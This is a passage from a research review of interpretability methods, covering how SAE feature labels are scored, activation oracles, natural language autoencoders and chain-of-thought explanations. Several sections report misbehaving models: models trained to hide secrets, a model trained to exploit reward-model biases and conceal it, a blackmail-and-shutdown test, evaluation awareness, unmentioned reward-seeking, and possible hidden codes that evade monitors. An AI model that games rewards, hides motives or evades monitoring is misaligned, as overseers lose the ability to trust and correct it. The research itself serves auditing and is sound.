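The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. Values above 0.75 indicate good reliability, and values below 0.5 indicate poor reliability. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when a feature's repeated scores differ more than expected by chance. *Purity*, in the last column, measures whether a feature's strongest activations all occur in text about the labelled concept. Each cell gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

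| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

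Rewording a label barely changed its simulation and detection scores, which is how a test of meaning should behave. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, even though it had agreed best with people in the comparison by Paulo and colleagues. The most damaging result is that scores depended on which examples were drawn, which should not matter. For one feature, five draws produced almost identical labels, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

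The detection scores of individual features on Pythia rose and fell across four text sources, but these changes mostly cancelled out in the average, which stayed between 0.66 and 0.69.

Van der Ben and colleagues then compared how much of the variance in scores came from these four pipeline choices and how much came from the SAE's design. On Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 50% of the variance in simulation scores, the text source for 38%, and the SAE's design for 2%. The design's share was at most 3% for every other combination of model and test except detection on Apertus, where the paper gives both 11% and 15%. A difference in scores between two SAEs in separate papers could therefore easily come from the pipelines.

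Some of the instability may come from the small size of the tests. Detection used at most ten activating excerpts per feature and ten others, far fewer than Paulo and colleagues used, and more examples should steady the scores. The simulation test also differed from the original because its prompt requested one number per text instead of one per token. A feature may really behave differently in Wikipedia articles and computer code, which could explain why scores varied with the text source. It is harder to explain in this way why scores also changed between two general collections of web text. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws before comparing designs.

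### Passing the test without reading the label

More examples would make a score steadier, but it could still measure the wrong thing. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well someone could do on these tests while ignoring both the label and the text. The main data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features with their labels and test results. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small, in which language models had judged 20 activating and 5 non-activating excerpts per feature.

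Simply counting the marked tokens gave a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had read the labels reached 0.838. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on activating excerpts and the accuracy on non-activating excerpts, so guessing gives 0.5.

The count gives away the answer because the software chooses marks differently for the two kinds of excerpt:

- In an activating excerpt, it marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum.
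- In a non-activating excerpt, it marks random tokens. To decide how many, it takes the average number of tokens with *any* activation in the activating excerpts and rounds up.

Weak activations increase the number of marks in non-activating excerpts but not in activating ones. As a result, non-activating excerpts had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for activating excerpts. In one run, every activating excerpt had one mark and every non-activating excerpt had two, so all 25 excerpts could be classified correctly just by counting marks.

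The score of 0.969 depends on knowing how many marks the software gave the non-activating excerpts in each run. Chen also tried a rule that used only the visible marks, accepting any excerpt with fewer marks than the run's maximum. In a preregistered test on 500 new features, this rule scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a smaller set of runs for Gemma, a newer model, the results were too uncertain to show whether the rule did better.

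A token's position in the excerpt also reveals where a feature is likely to fire. Neuronpedia cuts its stored excerpts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so that activation falls on the ninth token 91.3% of the time. A prediction that uses no label and assumes every feature fires only on the ninth token has an average correlation of 0.732 with the real values, which would pass for a good simulation score.

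To test whether the language models used these clues, Chen marked the non-activating excerpts in the same pattern as the activating ones. The accuracy of counting marks then fell to chance (0.499), but a Llama scorer's accuracy changed by only 0.001. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have relied somewhat on the marks' position, since it accepted activating excerpts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, but those excerpts may also have been harder to judge.

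Chen's control experiment gave more encouraging results for automated labels. It used 49 features and 64-token windows of ordinary web text, cut at random so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between answers supplied by the user. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when given the right label, and 0.013 when given a shuffled one. With an open Llama model of 8 billion parameters as the scorer, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. The labels clearly contained information about when the features fire, though a correlation of 0.331 falls far short of a complete description.

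Chen did not show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. Features that scored well on the stored excerpts tended to score well on the natural windows, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and removing the mark clues left the gap between two Gemma SAEs almost unchanged. But the ranking test was weak. When Chen planted a position clue in half of the features, the test missed it in all 200 trials. A score of 0.84 means little by itself. Chen recommends reporting it beside the best score that anyone can get on the same excerpts without the label, and a shuffled label is a useful second comparison.

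### When a feature fires and what it does

Chen also cites two 2026 studies in which SAEs trained on random, untrained networks, or given random feature directions, scored close to ordinary SAEs. A feature can evidently be easy to label without being useful to the model. The label describes the text that activates the feature, but not how that activation changes the model's output.

When OpenAI announced the original method, it gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences. The label "full stops" would be perfect in both cases and would score equally well.

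Huang and colleagues tested directly whether neurons have the effects their labels imply. Suppose a neuron is labelled "years" and the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". The researchers run the same prompt with a different year, copy the neuron's value from that run into the original one, and check whether the answer changes to match, as it should if the neuron carries the year to the output. They found little or no sign of such effects. The neurons may still contribute to the answer, because many of them may carry the same information, and replacing one may not be enough to change the result.

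Paulo and colleagues approached the problem from the other end, by labelling features according to their effects. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but it has no simple description in terms of the text that triggers it. Its detection score was only 0.6. They call this an *output feature*, and they score its label by intervention:

1. The target model continues a set of prompts normally.
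2. It continues the same prompts while the researchers steer it with the feature.
3. A scorer model calculates how probable the label is after reading each continuation.

The score is the average increase in the label's log probability:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{steered text}) - \log p(\text{label} \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

If steering makes the label "words about reputation" four times as probable, that pair of texts contributes $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Steering must be equally strong for every feature, because strong enough steering can make a model repeat the same words whatever the prompt, and those words are very easy to label.

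Real SAE features had higher intervention scores than random ones, and real labels scored higher than labels assigned at random. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that seem meaningless when judged by their triggers still have a recognisable effect. The experiment covered only one layer of one model, and steering may push a feature well beyond its usual strength. Still, anyone who wants to use a feature to control a model needs this kind of evidence, because a high fuzzing or detection score does not show how the feature affects the model's output.

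### Scoring features without labels

A low score on any of these tests may mean that the feature is meaningless or that the explainer model wrote a bad label for a meaningful one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem by testing features without labels. In their *intruder detection* test, a person or a language model sees five excerpts and has to find the one in which the feature does not fire. The feature fires at a similar strength in the other four. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

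Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SAEs for SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the other excerpts came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs but were somewhat lower on most features.

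They also tried a test that needs much less computation and no large language model. A small network turns each excerpt into a list of numbers, and the test measures whether excerpts on which the feature fires have more similar lists than the rest. The results were mostly close to chance and correlated only 0.48 with the human scores. Paulo and Belrose think the small network gave too little weight to the particular tokens on which the feature fired.

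In another version of the intruder test, the feature fired in all five excerpts, but much more weakly or strongly in one. If the feature meant the same thing at every strength, the odd one out could only be guessed. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when four excerpts came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest tenth. For many features, then, a label that fits the strongest activations will fit the weakest ones less well, and no choice of examples for the explainer model can fully fix that.

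Intruder detection does not use a label, but it still has a weakness of the older tests. It marks the tokens on which the feature fires, and random tokens in the intruder, so scattered or oddly placed marks could give the intruder away, much as they did in Chen's fuzzing data. The close agreement between Claude and the human judges does not rule this out, because both saw the same marks.

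## Training language models to describe activations in words

A feature label describes only one part of an activation. To work out what a model represents at a particular token, a researcher has to combine the labels of all the active features, and these leave out any concept the SAE failed to learn. A newer approach is to train a language model to describe the whole activation in sentences.

Two main kinds of model are trained to describe activations in words. An *activation oracle* answers questions about an activation, and it learns from questions whose answers the researchers already know. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) writes a description without being asked a question. A second model then tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and the description is scored by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, so the training needs no correct answers.

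### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built on an earlier method called LatentQA. They took a copy of the target model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) to accept activations as part of its prompt. The target model first reads some text, and the researchers record its activations at one layer. The oracle's prompt then contains the layer's number, a placeholder token for each recorded activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add the recorded activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$:

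$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same norm as $h_i$, so the oracle can handle activations of any norm. The oracle never receives the target model's input text.

Training used about a million examples:

- 64,000 questions about the instructions behind a conversation. The target model might have instructions to talk like a pirate, for example, and the oracle has to describe its tone.
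- 336,000 yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true.
- 600,000 exercises in predicting the words just before or after the recorded tokens. Any text can supply these, because it already contains the answer.

In harder tests, the oracle had to find something that a model had learned to hide. In a game called Taboo, 20 fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 9B each give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never write it. Karvonen and colleagues prompted each copy to reveal its word, recorded its activations and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, a Llama model followed encoded instructions that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle recovered them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier method, even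 though it had trained only on activations from the original models, which had not learned to hide anything.

### When to trust an oracle's answer

An oracle usually gives an answer even when it has little to go on, and the wording gives no sign of this. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used the Taboo game to look for a better measure of confidence. They tested four oracles on 6,000 samples each. Three of their methods were:

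- **Stated:** the oracle rates its own confidence from 0 to 100.
- **Agreement:** the oracle answers the same question 20 times, and the share of its most common answer is the confidence.
- **Candidates:** the researchers supply the 20 possible words and calculate how probable the oracle makes each one.

The last three columns of the table show how often a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

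| Target model | Correct, free text | Correct, candidates | Stated | Agreement | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The Gemma-2-9B oracle's stated confidence was useless because it wrote "100" almost every time. Scoring the candidates worked best. It also raised accuracy, because most of the wrong free-text answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", and on those samples scoring found the right word between a third and a half of the time. The oracle had therefore extracted information that was missing from its free-text answers.

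An auditor looking for an unknown motive has no list of candidates and has to rely on something like agreement. Vague answers are also common outside the game. Torrielli and colleagues cite work by Jakkli and others in which about half of the free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model under investigation can make it worse at reading that model. They tested versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding the same word. (The models and prompts differ from those of Karvonen and colleagues, so the 94% is not comparable with their 21%.)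 The failure was specific to the word hidden by the model used to train the oracle. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf".

The oracle still had the information, since a probe could identify the word from the oracle's own activations, and undoing the fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 made the oracle more likely to write it. The oracle probably learned to ignore the word because every training activation carried a trace of it but the correct answers hardly ever contained it. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret, and the experiment covered only one base model. Still, the results are a reason to train the oracle on the original model and then apply it to the fine-tuned copy, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

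### Descriptions scored by reconstruction

An oracle's user has to think of the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that works without one. A *verbalizer* $V$ reads an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. A *reconstructor* $R$ sees only the description and produces a vector. Both start as copies of the target model, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

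$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

To make this error easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.80 and the NLA's error is 0.24, the FVE is 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect copy.

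Each training step updates both models:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector, and the squared distance from the real activation is the error.
3. The training software adjusts the reconstructor's weights to reduce this error, as in ordinary regression.
4. It adjusts the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher rewards more probable. The reward is the negative of the error.

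Suppose the target model is reading a chronicle about the Korean court. If "a historical text" gives an error of 0.5 and "a chronicle of Korean court politics" gives 0.2, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write the second description.

The loss does not require the verbalizer to write readable English, and in early runs it sometimes produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text that stops at a random point and summarizes the features a language model would need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the last token's activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After the warm start, the FVE is usually 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty discourages the verbalizer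 from drifting too far from its starting point.

The warm start teaches the verbalizer another model's guesses about what the target is "thinking". The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and the reconstruction score may not reveal them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which an NLA that started with implausible descriptions reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the standard NLA's 0.70. But a judge found 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA.

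### Hidden codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which words no longer have their usual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their order. If the reconstructor relied on exact wording, these changes should have made the reconstruction much worse, but they lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE more, but this also removed information.

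A code based on swapped meanings could survive these checks. Imagine that the verbalizer always writes "penalty" for "reward" and vice versa, and the reconstructor swaps them back. A translation would preserve the swap. Denamganaï proves the general point. If $\sigma$ is any consistent, reversible relabelling of the descriptions, then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

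The rebuilt activations are identical, so every reconstruction score is too, although a person would read something different. The proof shows only that such a code is possible. To look for one in practice, Denamganaï gave the descriptions to the reconstructor from another model's NLA. For Qwen2.5-7B, it did as well as the original reconstructor. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better on some tests, which suggests that the descriptions relied partly on conventions specific to the original pair.

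### False claims

False statements are a much more visible problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who call them confabulations, found a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. The NLA's descriptions were more reliable on themes than on details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend reading descriptions for repeated themes.

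Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for three open models and found that false or unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. This standard is strict because a correct claim about what the model plans to write may have no support in the text so far. But many of the false claims were made up. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names.

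The same descriptions were still informative enough for a judge who saw nothing else to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Both results are possible because the reconstructor only has to produce an activation close to the original, and even a wrong name can show that the sentence is giving someone's real name. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), an audit of 1,517 claims from one NLA, also describes a case in which the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim.

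The reward can also overlook true information. If the activations that fit a description $z$ have the average $\mu(z)$, the lowest expected error for vectors of length 1 is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half of these directions. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the lowest error is 2 with or without the description. The verbalizer therefore gets no reward for the description, even though it is true and useful.

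Lek and colleagues therefore designed Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor choose "right". On all three models, Flow-NLA preserved much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in false claims.

Another remedy is to reward true statements directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final phase of training in which an LLM judge rewarded claims that it could verify and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, and little else got worse. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

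### Claims that nobody can look up

All of these checks compare a description with the text that the model read. But the claims that matter most to an auditor are about the model itself, such as what it plans to write or whether it suspects it is being tested. No document contains the answers, so researchers have to test these claims by experiment.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried editing a description to see whether the model's behaviour would follow. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with a line ending in "starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two vectors, $\Delta$,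 gave them a direction for steering the model at the line break:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

When the strength $\alpha$ was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The result also doesn't rule out that the vector simply made the word "mouse" more likely.

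Another edit avoided this problem. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number and gave it a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edit contained no numbers, so it must have changed something that affects the choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

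In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity to blackmail him. In one transcript it declined to do so and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can observe whether the model really suspected a test, but the researchers could change things that should affect its suspicion and see whether the descriptions changed too.

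The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response as showing awareness of a test if an LLM grader found a reference to a test in at least one of the 50 descriptions. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% on real conversations from claude.ai.

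Tests and real conversations differ in many ways, so the researchers also made individual tests more realistic. For example, they rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. Across eleven evaluations, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

The verbalizer seems to do more than recognise the format of an exam question. The grader was meant to exclude descriptions that mentioned only the format, and a steering experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers calculated the difference in activations between a prompt that announced a test and a matched prompt that did not. With the test questions unchanged, adding this vector raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.

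These results show that the measure moves in the right direction, but a rate of 26% does not mean that the model is 26% sure it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. The 50 tokens often missed the short passage where the model wrote this, and descriptions of neighbouring tokens showed no sign of the suspicion.

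### The unexpected Russian replies

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one conversation in which the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions of tokens before "vodka" already referred to Russian, and the model still replied in Russian when they changed the drink to champagne, so the word was probably not the trigger. The descriptions suggested that the model kept treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English.

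The researchers then examined five conversations with unexpected replies, one each in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the reply's language well before the reply began and almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer was not just naming languages at random.

This persistence suggested a fault in the training data. If someone had translated a Russian prompt into English but left the answer in Russian, a model trained on the pair would learn to infer the user's "real" language from subtle signs. The researchers later found training examples of this kind. This strongly supports the hypothesis, because the examples exist whether or not the descriptions were accurate. An oracle would probably have been less useful, because nobody would have thought to ask whether the user seemed Russian, and the question itself could have prompted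 a plausible guess.

### The auditing game

The other main test used a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper described 52 supposed biases of *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during training. These included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

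The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and use tools, and it won if it discovered the motive that connected the odd behaviours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA only on generic text, without the synthetic documents. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned from those documents.

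Anthropic reports that, without access to the model's training data, agents with the NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time, while agents with other tools won less than 3%. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read the NLA's descriptions of the response, some of which presented the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases. An SAE helped less because it had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the shared motive.

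At least 85% of these attempts still failed, and the test favoured the NLA in some ways. The researchers placed it at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from an NLA at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and a real auditor would not know in advance which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model.

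The NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours. It also did not help agents who could search only the first-stage training documents, because they found the invented paper almost immediately by searching for "reward model".

### Describing how two models differ

To find out what fine-tuning has changed, auditors can give the same prompt to the original and fine-tuned models, subtract one activation from the other and describe the difference. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) first tested whether NLAs can handle this kind of arithmetic. They combined activations to match analogies such as king − man + woman, and at the best token position the descriptions named the expected answer (in this case, "queen") 80% to 87% of the time.

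For most of the models that played Taboo, the descriptions of the differences revealed the secret word. The best tokens to read came before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model did not have to write anything. After further reinforcement learning on differences, descriptions more often named secret words that were absent from the training. The rate rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

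NLAs did worse at identifying broader changes. The researchers used three models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports, and graded AI agents' conclusions about them from 1 to 5. Agents with an NLA averaged 2.67, compared with 3.18 for an activation oracle and 3.55 for the activation difference lens, a method that needs no training. Agents that could only question the models averaged 1.80. The NLA's descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of the text and mentioned the subject only in passing, which misled the agents.

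An auditor can reuse an NLA on a lightly fine-tuned model, although reconstruction was noticeably worse for the largest one tested, Llama-3.3-70B. Reconstruction was too poor to use on Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen2.5 trained on over 5.5 trillion more tokens.

### The cost of reading every token

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts or for monitoring a model throughout its training. Training an NLA also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics processors, or 576 processor-hours. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B in about 90 processor-hours on the slightly newer H200.

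Auditors therefore have to choose which tokens to read, and they can miss important information if they choose poorly. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of activations from models playing Taboo named the secret word at only 14% to 27% of token positions.

Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations of neighbouring tokens and described the average. This made the secret word harder to find, because its signal is concentrated at the start of the reply. But it helped reveal when a model was inventing a fact, because the signal of invention runs through the whole invented passage. The benefit lasted until the averaging window became longer than the passage.

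### Whether the descriptions add anything to the text

A verbalizer or an oracle could perform well by reconstructing the target model's input text and inferring its answers from that text, which researchers call *text inversion*. The method would then only summarise a text that the auditor already has, using more compute than summarising it directly.

Text inversion cannot explain the Taboo results, because the secret word is absent from the text. Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on invented facts about 100 people. They then gave the models only a person's name and asked an oracle about details such as that person's favourite food. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% before oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Oracles can evidently read, though not reliably, some information that exists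 only in a model's weights.

When the text does contain the answer, a description cannot hold more information about it than the text does. Denamganaï measured how much survives. For each of about 95 conversations per model, an LLM wrote a true account of one aspect and then false versions that changed one or two details. A judge had to pick out the true account using either the NLA's description or the conversation itself. With $s$ as the judge's score and $f$ as its score when the evidence came from the wrong conversation, the gain was

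$$\frac{s - f}{1 - f}$$

For example, if $f$ is 0.60 and $s$ is 0.65, the gain is 12.5%. The descriptions gave the judge a gain of 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% from the conversations. An activation oracle's answers gave 19%. The NLA's descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an account came from, which fits the earlier finding that themes are more reliable than details.

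A description can still make information easier to use. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, a book's period, or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so this advantage may matter little to an auditor with a more capable model.

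Descriptions would be most valuable when they reveal facts about the model's processing that cannot be determined from the text, such as whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Researchers can check whether it did by removing the hint and running the model again. For two models, Denamganaï found that a probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. Judges learned little from these descriptions.

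In a similar test on Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing found that neither longer training nor their improved design helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, and cite a later test by Karvonen and others in which NLAs did not improve predictions of how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Denamganaï's probe results suggest that, at least for hints, the activations did contain the information but the verbalizer had not learned to report it.

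## Explanations as prompts and as training data

A language model can also write an explanation in ordinary text, without anyone reading its activations. Including such an explanation in a prompt or training set may make a model more accurate. The explanation may also show a reader what caused the model's answer, but it can do either without the other. For example, a model makes fewer mistakes when it writes out its arithmetic, but if the prompt contains a leaked answer, the model can write arithmetic that ends at that answer without mentioning the leak.

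### Writing the steps before the answer

In *chain-of-thought prompting*, the user gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer, either by adding an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" or by showing it a few worked examples. The steps can help because a model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, and every token it writes becomes input for the next. A model asked for 17 × 24 directly has to produce 408 almost at once. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it only has to add the two results.

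Chain of thought mostly helps with mathematics, logic and other symbolic problems. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as finding the shortest path in a graph), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. In the paper's own tests on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, up to 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. Even on symbolic problems, models did better when they wrote a formal plan and a solver ran it than when they used chain of thought.

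Explanations can also make a model less accurate. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested four models on three tasks with questions about short texts. In one task, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It was right 56.8% of the time with plain examples, 41.8% when it explained before answering, and 59.4% when it explained afterward. Only text-davinci-002, the most capable of the four, improved on all three tasks when it explained first, with gains of 5 to 15 percentage points.

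The explanations were often false. On a synthetic task where InstructGPT answered before explaining, 95% of its explanations supported its answer, but only 52% agreed with the passage. False explanations usually came with wrong answers, so Ye and Durrett used approximate measures of the explanations' factual accuracy to adjust the model's predictions. This raised the model's accuracy on all three tasks.

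### When models reason by default

Most of these early models answered directly unless someone prompted them to reason. Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, and the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users turn this off. This makes it hard to measure how much reasoning improves the answers, because measuring that requires a direct answer for comparison.

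Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared two ways of getting a direct answer from 36 models. They *requested* one by telling the model to give only its final answer, or *forced* one by writing the start of the answer themselves and stopping the model after at most 16 tokens. On 398 competition mathematics problems, chain of thought raised the accuracy of Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over its requested answers and 16.0 points over its forced ones.

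The difference arose because the model kept reasoning when told not to, and 79% of its requested answers ran past 16 tokens. Suppose that long answers are as accurate as chain of thought and short ones are as accurate as forced answers. With $w$ as the share of long answers, and $C$ and $F$ as the accuracy with chain of thought and with forced answers, the gain over requested answers should be

$$(1-w)(C-F) = (1-0.79)\times 16.0 \approx 3.4$$

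This is close to the measured 2.7. Across 29 open-weight models, switching between the two baselines reversed which of two models gained more in about one pair in five. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer, so many reported gains are probably too small. (Sprague and colleagues did check that direct answers came early in the output.)

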